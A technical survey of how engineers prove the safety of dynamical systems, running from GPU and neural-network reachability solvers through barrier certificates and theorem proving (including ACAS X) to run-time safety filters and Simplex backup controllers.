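Graphics processors can now solve small reachability problems in milliseconds. In a standard test called Air3D, a pursuing aircraft and an evading aircraft fly at constant speed with limited turn rates. The three state variables describe the pursuer's position and heading relative to the evader. Weekly and Bayen compute the tube for this problem in 9 milliseconds on one workstation GPU. A four-dimensional pursuit problem with 31 points per dimension takes 16 milliseconds. Such computations used to take minutes to hours, so engineers ran them once in advance.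 A robot can now recompute its tube whenever the wind or the obstacles change, but only if its model has at most four variables.

A coarser grid helps little because it loses too much detail. With 31 points per dimension, six variables need about 0.9 billion values, which fit into about 7 gigabytes. But if two of those variables are positions in an area 6 m wide, the points are 0.2 m apart, and a collision zone with a radius of 0.36 m is fewer than four cells across. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, put the practical limit at about five dimensions and note that numerical errors quickly accumulated in attempts to reach seven with very coarse grids.

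### Splitting a large problem into small ones

Some problems have fewer dimensions than they seem to. Two aircraft have six state variables between them, but a collision depends only on their relative position, so Air3D needs only three.

Other systems split into *self-contained subsystems*, groups of variables that evolve independently of the variables outside the group. If a drone's north-south motion does not affect its east-west motion, two grids of 10⁴ points can replace one of 10⁸. The solver computes a tube for each subsystem and combines them. Whether the combination is safe depends on how the unsafe set is built. A drone is inside a box-shaped obstacle only if both coordinates are in the box's range. If the disturbance can force the drone into the box, it can also force each coordinate into its range, so the states lost in both subsystems include every state lost in the full system.

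The opposite case, a lost state that the union of the tubes misses, is more dangerous. Suppose the car is 40 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, with a truck 2 m behind it at the same speed that can brake at only 4 m/s². Neither two-body problem is lost on its own, since the car can avoid the obstacle by braking and the truck by not braking. But the truck needs 50 m to stop and the car can leave it at most 42 m, so a crash is certain. The union misses this state because the car has to avoid both the obstacle and the truck with the same control input.

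*Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) proves that, with disturbances, the union of the subsystems' sets can be smaller than the true set. This is harmless when the set contains the states from which a vehicle can reach a goal, since every state in the union can still reach it. When the set contains unsafe states, however, the union can leave some of them out. Bansal and Tomlin give an example with two evaders and one pursuer. From some positions the pursuer can force the evaders to collide with each other, although none of the three pairs would be in danger on its own.

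### Grids with guaranteed bounds

Even on a small problem, an ordinary grid solver does not quite produce a proof. Its answer approaches the true one as the grid spacing shrinks, but at any particular spacing the computed tube may be too large in some places and too small in others. For example, a cell covering gaps from 24 to 26 m and speeds from 19 to 21 m/s contains both cars that can stop with more than 3 m to spare and cars that cannot stop in time, so one number cannot describe them all.

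Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, store two numbers per cell, a lower and an upper bound on V. To find where a cell can lead, their program simulates one step from the cell's centre. It then surrounds the result with a box large enough to contain the successor of every other state in the cell. The lower bound assumes the worst cell that this box touches, and the upper bound assumes the best:

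lower(cell) = min{ lowest margin in the cell, max over controls of the min of lower(next cell) }

The upper bound uses the highest margin in the cell and the maximum over next cells. The whole cell is safe if the lower bound is positive, and lost if the upper bound is zero or negative. Otherwise the cell's status is unknown, and the program splits it along its longest side and tries again.

One test used a car that moves at constant speed around a circular obstacle and has three steering options. On a grid of 1.7 million cells, the method proved 56 per cent of the cells safe and 27 per cent lost, leaving 17 per cent undecided. The safety proof holds for unlimited time, but only at the sampled instants, which are 0.3 seconds apart, and it assumes no disturbance. For a related task, in which the vehicle must also reach a target, the program classified between 88 and 98 per cent of the state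 space for models with two to four variables. The bounds make the grid's results reliable but do not reduce the number of cells, and with five variables the program had classified only 11.5 per cent when it ran out of its 18 gigabytes of memory.

### Training a network on the equation

Bansal and Tomlin replaced the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of V. Their method, DeepReach, needs no examples of correct values. At each training step, it picks about 65,000 random states, computes the network's slopes there by differentiation, and inserts them into the left side of the variational inequality. The result, called the *residual*, is zero for the true value function. Training adjusts the network to bring the residual closer to zero.

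Because the equation involves slopes, the network has to represent slopes well, and Bansal and Tomlin found that sine functions in its layers worked far better than the usual alternatives. Training starts at τ = 0, where V = g is known, and gradually extends to longer horizons. The network has fewer than a million parameters whatever the number of dimensions. Air3D took 16 hours, and the error in the volume of its tube was 0.43 per cent. The same game in six variables took 17 hours, and a version with two evaders, which has nine variables, took 20. Bansal and Tomlin do not expect the method to overcome the curse of dimensionality in general, and suggest that the value functions of many common robots may have a simple structure.

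Later work has addressed several weaknesses:

- The boundary of the tube matters most, but random states rarely fall near it. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, generate race-car trajectories that only just stay on the track. They start where the car touches the edge while moving parallel to it, calculate backward in time, and add the resulting states to the training data.
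- For some systems, no formula gives the best control and worst disturbance. Li, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation*, find them numerically during training, in problems with up to 50 variables. Some of their large problems combine independent copies of a two-variable game, so the number of variables overstates the difficulty.
- Residual training is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, avoid the residual and train one network per time slice. Each value is a weighted average of the value in the next slice and the value a short step ahead under the best control, capped at the current margin. Repeating this update converges to a single function, which gives the network a stable target. Their formulation has no disturbance.

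In *MADR*, Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues (2025) give the network approximate answers to learn from. From a random state, their program tries 100 control sequences at a time against a disturbance that follows the network's current estimate of the worst case. The smallest margin in the best run becomes a training label. Reversing the roles of control and disturbance produces a second set of labels. In a six-variable pursuit game, they report an overlap of 0.997 with the true solution, compared with 0.969 for DeepReach.

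The second figure overstates DeepReach's accuracy. The true tube fills 7.51 per cent of the tested region, MADR's fills 7.82 per cent and DeepReach's fills only 4.60 per cent, so DeepReach labelled at least 39 per cent of the lost states safe. The overlap scores are consistent with these volumes only if they compare the safe regions, which are so large that a badly undersized tube barely changes the scores.

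### Why the sign of the error matters

DeepReach penalises positive and negative residuals equally, although their consequences differ. Suppose one network learns V = s − v²/20 for the braking car, as if the brakes delivered 10 m/s², and another learns V = s − v²/13.3, as if they delivered only 6.7 m/s². At 20 m/s the residuals are +4 and −4, so the penalty is the same. The first network puts the minimum safe distance at 20 m, so it labels every car between 20 and 25 m away safe, although all of them will crash. The second puts it at 30 m, which reduces performance somewhat but causes no collisions.

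A function is a *subsolution* if it never makes either branch positive and does not exceed g at τ = 0. By the comparison principle, a subsolution never exceeds the true value function. Its tube therefore contains the true tube, just as an over-approximation contains the true forward reachable set. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) trains networks to be subsolutions. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) pursues the same idea and also over-approximates obstacles, replacing two discs with one that covers both.

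ConDR builds part of the requirement into the network's output:

V_θ = g − τ · softplus(N_θ)

N_θ is the network's raw output, and softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ) is always positive. Whatever the network's weights, V_θ equals g at τ = 0 and is smaller than g afterwards, so the obstacle branch is never positive.

No such construction exists for the differential branch, whose value is r = ∂V/∂τ − H. Training therefore penalises r only when it is above −ε, where ε is a small safety margin, so an error smaller than ε still leaves r negative. On its own, this penalty would favour a network that classifies every state as lost. A second term prevents this by requiring either r to be close to −ε or V_θ to be close to g at each state. A third, weaker term discourages values of r far below −ε.

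In a test without the last two terms, the network did label every state lost, so it gave no useful information about which way to turn. When it was used to steer an aircraft in Air3D, 35 per cent of runs led to collisions, twice as many as with no intervention.

The caution has a known price if training succeeds perfectly. The exact solution V_ε of the shifted problem satisfies

V − ετ ≤ V_ε ≤ V

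The upper limit holds because V_ε is a subsolution. For the lower limit, subtracting ετ from V leaves its slopes in the state variables unchanged and lowers ∂V/∂τ by exactly ε, so V − ετ meets the shifted requirement and, by the comparison principle, lies below V_ε. For the braking car, an ε of 0.1 m/s and a horizon of 2.5 seconds would move the limit from 25 m to at most 25.25 m. The margin also covers modelling errors that change H by no more than ε.

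### Correcting a network that is not quite a subsolution

Real networks miss the target at some states, but an upper bound on r would still be enough for a proof. Suppose r never exceeds some number δ. Then V_θ − δτ is a subsolution, by the same subtraction as before, and the set of states with V_θ ≤ δT contains the true tube for every τ up to the horizon T.

The condition has to hold at every state and time, but Givens and colleagues could only sample it. They evaluated the residual at 200,000 random points and set δ slightly above the 99th percentile. This gives 99.9 per cent confidence that the bound holds on 99 per cent of the domain. The comparison principle gives no guarantee if the bound fails anywhere in the rest. In Air3D the tube fills only 8.6 per cent of the state space, so the remaining 1 per cent is not negligible. They therefore do not call the corrected tube a formal certificate.

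The experiments still show a clear improvement. The residual had the wrong sign at 1 to 3 per cent of sampled points for ConDR, compared with 25 to 52 per cent for DeepReach and MADR. All figures in the table below are percentages. The collision rates were measured with each network taking over the controls whenever it labelled the current state lost.

| Measure | State variables | No network | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR |
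|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost states labelled safe | 3 | – | 0.22 | 2.66 | 0.09 |
| Lost states labelled safe | 6 | – | 1.23 | 1.96 | 0.06 |
| Runs ending in collision | 3 | 26.5 | 8.3 | 21.9 | 4.7 |
| Runs ending in collision | 6 | 18.2 | 11.8 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Runs ending in collision | 9 | 15.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Runs ending in collision | 13 | 8.5 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 5.2 |

The three- and six-variable systems are two versions of the same aircraft game. The nine-variable system consists of three cooperating vehicles, and the 13-variable system is a quadrotor avoiding a pillar. Neither of the last two has an adversary, and nobody can compute their true tubes for comparison. Some of the starting states in the table may have been lost from the start, so even a perfect controller might not have brought the collision rates to zero.

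That explanation does not apply to another test, because every run began from a state known to be safe. In the three-variable game, ConDR had no collisions against a simple pursuer and collided in 0.4 per cent of runs against a stronger one. In the six-variable game, it collided in 7.8 per cent of runs against the stronger pursuer, compared with 9.8 per cent for DeepReach, even though it labelled almost no lost states as safe. The labels depend only on the sign of V_θ, but steering away from danger depends on its slopes, which can be wrong even where the sign is right.

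The comparison may also understate MADR's performance. Givens and colleagues trained the networks for the three- and six-variable games for 15,000 rounds, while Teoh and colleagues used 150,000 for their own six-variable game. But the quadrotor networks had similar amounts of training in both papers, and MADR still prevented few collisions there.

An alternative is to train DeepReach as usual and raise its threshold until it misses few lost states. With at most 1 per cent missed, the resulting tube is 2 per cent larger than ConDR's in the three-variable game and slightly smaller in the six-variable one. One-sided training therefore has little advantage in volume over shifting the threshold, but its advantage is greater when the tube is used to prevent collisions. In the three-variable game, the shifted versions of DeepReach and MADR had to intervene 60 to 80 per cent more often than ConDR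 to avoid all collisions.

Other methods also turn an error bound into a safety margin. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) estimates values by random sampling and leaves a state undecided if its estimated value is smaller in magnitude than the total error. The guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, and one part of the error does not shrink with more computation. *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations* (2026) proves a counterpart of the δτ correction for systems with random noise, again provided that the residual bound holds everywhere.

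These corrections grow with the time remaining, so they become useless over an unlimited horizon. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions of Lyapunov and Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations* (2026) illustrates this with the system dx/dt = −x, which decays towards zero, and a value function that adds up x² over all future time. The residual can stay below any chosen limit and still add up to an infinite error if it shrinks too slowly as the system settles. To bound the error over unlimited time, the paper requires the residual to shrink at least in proportion to x².

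## Proving that a system never leaves a safe set

The methods described so far mostly prove safety only up to a time horizon. An invariant set that contains every initial state and no unsafe state proves safety for unlimited time. We can check that a set is invariant without computing trajectories, because the equations of motion give the direction of travel at every state.

### Nagumo's condition on the boundary

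A trajectory is continuous, so it can leave a set only through the boundary. In 1942 the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo used this fact to find a condition for invariance that is both necessary and sufficient. Menner and Lavretsky (2024), in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*, made his German paper available in English. Ghorbal, Sogokon and Platzer (2015), in *A Hierarchy of Proof Rules for Checking Positive Invariance*, give the modern form, for a closed set S and a system dx/dt = f(x) with exactly one solution from each starting state. The set S is invariant if and only if every state x on its boundary satisfies

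lim inf (as λ → 0⁺) of dist(x + λf(x), S) / λ = 0

where dist is the distance to the nearest point of S. Roughly, the velocity at the boundary must point into the set or along its edge. For example, a system that circles the centre of a disc of radius 1 satisfies the condition. From the edge, a straight step of 0.1 along the tangent ends 0.005 outside the disc, and a step of 0.01 ends only 0.00005 outside, so the overshoot shrinks faster than the step.

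Without the assumption of a single solution, the condition does not guarantee that a system stays in the set. Suppose x grows at the rate √x when it is positive and stays constant otherwise, and let S be the states with x ≤ 0. The velocity at the boundary is zero, so the condition holds. A system that starts at 0 can stay there forever, but x = t²/4 also solves the equation from the same starting point, and it leaves S immediately. Nagumo's first theorem guarantees only that some solution stays in the set for a while. He needed a further condition on f to cover all solutions.

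Ghorbal and colleagues call the criterion powerful but generally intractable. It is much easier to use when the set consists of the states where some function is zero or negative, because one can then check how that function changes over time.

### Barrier certificates

Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, turned this idea into a practical method for systems with a fixed controller. For a closed loop dx/dt = f(x, d), a *barrier certificate* is a differentiable function B that satisfies three conditions:

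- B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state
- ∇B(x) · f(x, d) ≤ 0 at every state and for every allowed disturbance

The expression in the last condition is the rate at which B changes along a trajectory. If a trajectory led from an initial state to an unsafe one, B would be zero or negative at the start and positive at the end, so it would have to rise somewhere in between. But its rate of change is never positive, so no such trajectory exists. This argument holds for trajectories of any length, so one function can prove safety for all trajectories over unlimited time.

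The invariant set of the fully braking car fits this pattern. The gap that will remain when the car stops is h = s − v²/(2b). Its time derivative is zero, so if h ≥ 0 at the start, it stays that way. The barrier certificate is B = −h, which is positive whenever s is negative.

Certificates can also allow for disturbances. Suppose the car starts 30 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and its deceleration a may vary between 7 and 8 m/s². A candidate certificate is B = v² − ks, where k is a positive constant. B changes at the rate v(k − 2a), which is never positive if k is at most 14. At the start, B is 400 − 30k, which is zero or negative if k is at least 13.4. Any k from 13.4 to 14 therefore gives a certificate that proves the car safe, however the deceleration varies within its range.

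A hybrid system needs one function per mode. Each function must satisfy the conditions within its own mode, and a jump from a state where the old mode's function is zero or negative must land in a state where the new mode's function is also zero or negative.

Requiring that B never rises anywhere is stricter than necessary, since only the boundary matters. Prajna and Jadbabaie also proposed a weaker version that imposes the last condition only where B = 0. Sogokon, Ghorbal and colleagues point out in *Vector Barrier Certificates and Comparison Systems* (2018) that this version is unsound in some degenerate cases. Suppose x starts at −1, increases at a constant rate of 1 and is unsafe at 1. The function B = x³ is negative at the start and positive at the unsafe state, and its rate of change, 3x², is zero where B = 0. All the weakened conditions hold, yet the system reaches the unsafe state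 after 2 seconds. The weaker version becomes sound if the rate of change must be strictly negative where B = 0. According to Maghenem and Sanfelice in *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions*, the non-strict inequality is also enough if the gradient of B is nonzero everywhere on the boundary and f does not change too abruptly.

Another relaxation requires the rate of change of B to be at most λB, for a constant λ. The product of B and e^(−λt) then never increases, so B cannot become positive if it starts at zero or below.

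When a system is subject to random noise, a certificate B can bound the probability of failure. If B is never negative, is at least 1 on the unsafe set and never rises on average, then the probability of reaching the unsafe set from a state x is at most B(x). If B starts at 0.01, this probability is at most 1 per cent, because a higher probability would push the later average of B above 0.01. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2007) presents a method for computing such bounds. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) uses functions that also depend on time to bound the probability of leaving the safe set within a given period.

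### Finding a certificate with sums of squares

If the equations of motion are polynomials, a computer can search for a polynomial B. The conditions then require certain polynomials to be nonnegative, which is hard to check in general but easy for a polynomial that is a sum of squares. For example, 2x² − 2xy + y² equals x² + (x − y)², so it is never negative.

Most of the conditions need to hold only on part of the state space, such as the unsafe set. Suppose that set consists of the states with g(x) ≥ 0. The program looks for a polynomial σ that is itself a sum of squares and makes

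B − ε − σg

a sum of squares too, for a small positive ε. Wherever g is nonnegative, B must then be at least ε. The other conditions take a similar form. For the car, the unsafe set is where −s is positive, and writing B as v² + k(−s) shows at a glance that B is positive there.

A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals ZᵀQZ, where Z is a list of monomials such as 1, x, y, x² and xy, and Q is a positive semidefinite matrix. The program fixes the degree of B and solves for its coefficients. These enter the equations linearly, so the search is a *semidefinite program*, a convex problem in which every local optimum is also global.

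The amount of computation depends on the size of Q. If the polynomials have degree 4, Q has 10 rows for three variables, 66 for ten and 1,326 for fifty. With degree 8, it has 1,001 rows for ten variables. For a fixed degree, the computation grows only polynomially with the number of variables, but nobody knows in advance which degree is sufficient.

One of Prajna and Jadbabaie's examples has two state variables and an uncertain parameter. The initial set contains a point where the system can rest, and trajectories that start near it take arbitrarily long to move away. Forward propagation over a finite horizon therefore cannot prove the system safe, but a certificate of degree 4 did.

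Another example has three state variables and a controller that switches on and off. One variable must stay below 5 in magnitude despite a disturbance of up to 1. With the multiplier λ fixed at zero, the search proved safety only for disturbances of up to 0.005. Prajna and Jadbabaie then let λ be an unknown polynomial. λB is then a product of two unknowns, so the problem is no longer convex, and the program has to improve λ and B in turn. Improving λ raised the limit to 0.625, and improving B then raised it to 1. This search avoids the flaw in the weaker boundary condition because a polynomial λ stays bounded along any trajectory over a finite time, so the argument for a fixed λ still applies.

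Semidefinite solvers calculate with rounded numbers, which can invalidate the result. If the car brakes at exactly 8 m/s² and starts exactly 25 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, only k = 16 works. If the solver returns 16.0000001, the resulting function rises slightly and doesn't prove safety. Sogokon and colleagues report that numerical errors make most certificates found this way subtly incorrect, and they adjusted the coefficients of one of their own by hand. A candidate certificate therefore needs an exact check before it counts as a proof.

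### Learning a candidate and checking it

Since a separate check is needed anyway, the search does not have to be rigorous. In counterexample-guided learning, a program fits a candidate function, often a neural network, to the conditions at a finite number of sampled states. A solver looks for any state, sampled or not, that violates a condition. If it finds one, the program adds that state to the sample and fits the function again. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the candidate is a valid certificate. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate, 2021) uses this method.

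For the car with variable braking, the program might begin with k = 20, which satisfies the conditions at the initial and unsafe states. The solver could return the state v = 10 with a deceleration of 7 m/s², where B rises at a rate of 60. Adding this state restricts the program to k ≤ 14. If it then tries k = 13.5, the solver finds no further violation.

Neural networks can represent shapes that would require polynomials of very high degree, and the equations of motion don't have to be polynomials. But the solver has to rule out violations throughout a continuous region, and the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of variables or the size of the network. The loop may also run forever, with each new candidate failing somewhere else.

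### What a failed search means

If the search finds no certificate, the result is inconclusive. The system may be unsafe, or a certificate may exist only at a higher degree. Some nonnegative polynomials, such as x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, are also not sums of squares, so a program that searches for sums of squares can miss a valid certificate even at the right degree.

Some safe systems have no polynomial certificate of any degree. Sogokon and colleagues give the example dx/dt = y, dy/dt = x, which starts with x and y both zero or negative and is unsafe when x > 0. The system is safe because neither variable can increase while both are zero or negative. But any certificate B must be zero on the boundary between the initial and unsafe states, where x = 0 and y ≤ 0. A polynomial that is zero on half a line is zero on the whole line, so B would also be zero at x = 0, y = 1. From there the system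 moves into the unsafe set, where B is positive, so B would have to rise. Sogokon and colleagues solve the problem with a pair of functions, x and y, each of which limits how fast the other can grow.

Several theorems show when a certificate must exist if one does not insist on polynomials:

- Prajna and Rantzer (2005), in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, proved that every safe system has one if some function strictly decreases along all trajectories in the region of interest. This excludes regions that contain a resting point or a repeating cycle.
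- Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, proved a similar result for systems that remain safe when their equations change slightly.

Without such assumptions, even a continuous certificate may not exist. In a counterexample by Maghenem and Sanfelice, the system starts at rest at the origin and every other state is unsafe. Infinitely many circles surround the origin, shrinking towards it. Trajectories on a circle stay on it, and those between two circles spiral out towards the larger one. Since B never rises along a trajectory, its value on each circle is at least as high as on the next larger one. B must be positive on every circle, because those states are unsafe. A continuous B would therefore also be positive at the origin, but it must be zero or negative there because the system starts there. Maghenem and Sanfelice show that certificates that also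 depend on time do not have this limitation.

### Deductive proof with KeYmaera X

KeYmaera X is a *theorem prover*, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Its rules belong to *differential dynamic logic*, which describes a hybrid system as a small program containing differential equations. The formula [α]P means that P holds after every possible run of the program α. For the braking car, with b > 0, the safety claim is

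v² ≤ 2bs → [s′ = −v, v′ = −b & v ≥ 0] s ≥ 0

The part after the & sign restricts the motion to times when v is not negative.

The central rule for differential equations uses *differential invariants*. To prove that an inequality continues to hold, one differentiates both sides and shows that the derivatives satisfy the corresponding inequality. Both sides of v² ≤ 2bs have the derivative −2bv, so this inequality is a differential invariant. Ghorbal and colleagues note that for a set of the form B ≤ 0, the rule amounts to the barrier certificate conditions. The rule also handles equations and combinations of several inequalities.

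The rule fails when applied directly to s ≥ 0, because it would require −v ≥ 0 and the car is moving forward. A *differential cut* solves this by first proving another invariant, here v² ≤ 2bs, and then adding it to the assumptions. Since v² is never negative, s ≥ 0 follows by arithmetic.

Other rules break up the rest of the program. To prove a claim about a controller that may either accelerate or brake, one proves it for each choice. For a control cycle that repeats indefinitely, it is enough to find a property that one cycle preserves. These rules leave statements about real numbers, which an exact decision procedure can settle, though it becomes prohibitively slow for large formulas.

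A finished proof has no rounding errors and can cover every value of b at once. The main drawback is that a person usually has to find the invariants and guide the proof. Software can suggest candidate invariants. *Pegasus* (2020) describes a generator that searches for several kinds of barrier certificate, though the results often contain numerical inaccuracies. Chen and Sankaranarayanan point out that if a proof fails, the user has to work out whether the system is unsafe or the invariant is too weak.

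### Which advice from ACAS X is safe

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system for airliners, developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration. It advises pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, using a large table of scores that an optimiser computed from a probabilistic model of encounters. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) identifies the positions from which each kind of advice is safe, proves the result in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, and compares it with the advice in the table.

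In the model, the two aircraft approach each other horizontally at a constant speed, and the intruder keeps its vertical speed. The pilot accelerates vertically at no less than a given rate until reaching the advised climb or descent rate. A state is unsafe if the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude, and one is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. It accelerates at 8 feet per second squared, so it reaches that rate in 3.1 seconds and gains 39 feet. It gains the other 61 feet in another 2.4 seconds. If the aircraft are closing at 800 feet per second, the advice is safe only if given when they are at least about 4,950 feet apart. If the pilot takes five seconds to react, this minimum distance rises to about 8,950 feet.

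Jeannin and colleagues described the safe region for each kind of advice in two ways. One description refers to all future moments of the encounter and suits the safety proof. The other consists of explicit formulas that a computer can evaluate quickly for each entry in the table. They proved the two descriptions equivalent and extended the result to pilots who react late.

The comparison with the version of ACAS X then under development revealed counterexamples, states in which a pilot who followed the advice could still come too close to the intruder. ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a moment later, so not every counterexample would end in a collision. In follow-up work, the team therefore also identified states from which later advice can still keep the aircraft apart. The theorem does not cover an intruder that changes its vertical speed. Versions of ACAS X that replace the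 table with neural networks need other methods.

### Turning zonotope computations into checked proofs

Set-propagation tools such as CORA need far less human effort than theorem provers, but these tools round their calculations, and nobody has formally verified one that is based on zonotopes. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) uses such a tool to find the invariant set and the theorem prover KeYmaera X to check it.

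Hellwig and colleagues consider digital controllers that choose a new input at regular intervals. The numerical tool computes a zonotope of states and permitted inputs. Starting from any state and input in the zonotope, the system must stay within the safety limits until the next decision, and some permitted input must then be available again. They proved in differential dynamic logic that these two conditions guarantee safety over any number of intervals, so only one interval has to be checked for each new system.

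For that check, KeYmaera X constructs a Taylor model of the motion and verifies its error bounds by comparing derivatives, much as it does for a differential invariant. It then encloses the Taylor model in a zonotope and must show that this zonotope lies inside another. The general decision procedure is too slow here because the zonotopes typically have 10 to 20 generators.

A *witness* makes the containment easy to check. In one dimension, take the points 1 + 2α and the points 4β, with α and β between −1 and 1. The first set lies inside the second because 1 + 2α = 4(0.25 + 0.5α), and the expression in brackets lies between −0.25 and 0.75, which is within the range allowed for β. The numbers 0.25 and 0.5 are the witness. In higher dimensions, a linear program finds such numbers quickly, and KeYmaera X only has to confirm them. Solving the linear program with exact fractions would be orders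 of magnitude slower, so Hellwig and colleagues proved a version of the rule that tolerates small rounding errors if the inner zonotope has enough room.

They tried the method on two systems with two state variables each, a point mass and a jet engine model. This is not a complete proof, because they checked the containment by eye in a plot instead of applying their rule. The Taylor model for the point mass also seems to omit the disturbance. Its error bound allows the position to drift by about a millionth of a metre per second, whereas they ran the numerical tool with disturbances of up to 0.1 m/s.

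### Sets that a system may leave but must return to

In this scheme the system may leave the invariant set between decisions, as long as it returns by the next one. *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (Liu and Mallada, 2025) extends this idea to *τ-recurrent* sets. A set is τ-recurrent if trajectories that start in it keep returning at least once every τ seconds. A system that starts in such a set is safe if no excursion of that length can reach an unsafe state.

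In the system dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −x, for example, every state rotates around the origin. A square centred on the origin is not invariant, because its corners rotate out past its sides. But after a quarter turn, which takes about 1.57 seconds, every state that started in the square is back inside. If the square is 2 wide, no trajectory from it gets farther than √2 from the origin. If all unsafe states lie farther out than that, the system is safe forever, and checking a quarter turn is enough to prove it.

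Liu and Mallada consider systems whose controller can still choose its inputs, as control barrier functions also do. Their condition on a function h is that, from every state x in a region slightly larger than the set h ≥ 0, some sequence of inputs satisfies

max over 0 < t ≤ τ of e^(γt) h(x(t)) ≥ h(x)

where γ is positive and may depend on whether h is positive or negative at time t. If h(x) is zero or positive, h must be zero or positive again within τ seconds, so the system returns to the set. An ordinary barrier function has to fit the dynamics closely. Here, under some conditions, the distance to the boundary of a suitable set is enough, counted as positive inside the set and negative outside, so the user has to find only the set.

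However, their safety theorem has a gap. It requires the set to be disjoint from the backward reachable tube over τ seconds, which contains the states from which every choice of inputs leads to an unsafe state. The proof needs a stronger condition, that no permitted input can take the system from the set to an unsafe state in that time. Suppose a robot on a line can move either way at up to 1 m/s, the set runs from −1 to 0 m, and the unsafe states lie between 0.1 and 0.2 m. The robot can always stand still, so no state in the set belongs to the tube. But it can also drive from 0 to 0.15 m and back in 0.3 seconds. If the required return time is one second, the robot meets it but passes through unsafe states. A fixed controller leaves no choice of inputs, so the two conditions are the same and the proof is valid.

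To check recurrence, Liu and Mallada simulate trajectories and extend each result to nearby starting states. If f changes by at most L times the distance between two states, trajectories under the same inputs move apart by at most a factor of e^(Lt). In the rotating system, L is 1 and the factor over a quarter turn is 4.8. If a trajectory ends 0.1 inside the square, then all trajectories that start within about 0.02 of its starting state also end inside the square. Graphics processors can run many simulations in parallel, but the number needed to cover a region grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

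## Enforcing safety while the system runs

A barrier certificate proves the safety of one fixed controller, so every change to the controller requires a new proof. Such proofs are impractical for large neural networks and frequently updated software, and impossible for human pilots. Engineers can instead leave the controller unverified and add a *safety filter*, a component that checks each proposed control input during operation and changes it only when necessary to keep the system safe.

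### Why a small supervisor is easier to verify

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the general arrangement, which engineers call *run-time assurance*. An unverified primary controller proposes an input, and a verified supervisor either passes it on or replaces it. The safety proof must show that the state stays in an invariant set whatever the primary controller proposes. The proof therefore becomes no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and it remains valid when someone replaces that controller.

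The supervisor's task is also much simpler. The main software of a driverless car has to read signs, predict what pedestrians will do and choose lanes. A supervisor that protects the car from a stationary obstacle only has to compare v² with 2bs. But the supervisor's program and its model of the car have to be correct, and its sensors and the brakes have to work. Hobbs and colleagues also think that some confidence in the primary controller is still necessary.

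### Switching to a backup controller

In the *Simplex architecture*, the supervisor consists of a simple backup controller, a monitor and a switch. At each decision it goes through these steps:

1. Predict the state that the proposed input would produce by the next decision.
2. Check whether the backup controller could keep the system safe from that state.
3. If so, apply the proposed input.
4. If not, apply the backup controller's input.

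The proof is by induction. Suppose the backup controller can keep the system safe from the current state. If the supervisor accepts the proposal, it has already checked that the backup controller can also keep the system safe from the next state. If it rejects the proposal, the backup controller takes over from the current state, where it works by assumption. Either way, the backup controller can still keep the system safe at the next decision.

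Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, with half a second between decisions, and the primary controller proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². By the rule from the first section, the car can still stop in time afterwards only if the obstacle is now at least 37.8 m away. The supervisor therefore accepts the proposal if the obstacle is 40 m away and brakes if it is 37 m away.

If a large invariant set is already available, the check is a quick membership test. Otherwise the supervisor can simulate the backup controller until the system reaches a *backup set*, a small set in which it can certainly remain safe. Examples are a car standing still, an aircraft circling at a safe height, and a spacecraft in a safe orbit. Small sets are much easier to find than large ones, but the supervisor has to run a simulation at every decision, and its prediction becomes less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.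 The simulation also checks only separate points in time, so a strict proof needs a bound on the motion between them.

With simulation, even the backup controller needs no proof, because if it fails to find a new safe manoeuvre, the system can continue with the last one that passed the check. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) describes a filter that works this way. The filter predicts the state that the proposed input would lead to, then samples many control sequences from that state. If at least one sequence is safe and ends in a safe resting state, the filter accepts the proposed input and stores the sequence. Otherwise, it applies the next input from the sequence it stored earlier.

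Drawing too few samples causes needless interventions but no accidents. Park and colleagues prove a probabilistic limit on how restrictive the filter can be. The planning horizon must be longer than the time the vehicle needs to stop, which is 2.5 seconds for the car at 20 m/s. The proof also assumes that the model predicts the motion exactly, with no disturbance.

Switching makes interventions abrupt, since the car either follows the primary controller's commands or brakes fully. Near the boundary, the supervisor may also switch back and forth rapidly, which wears out brakes and motors. Some designs therefore keep the backup controller active until a separate release condition is met.

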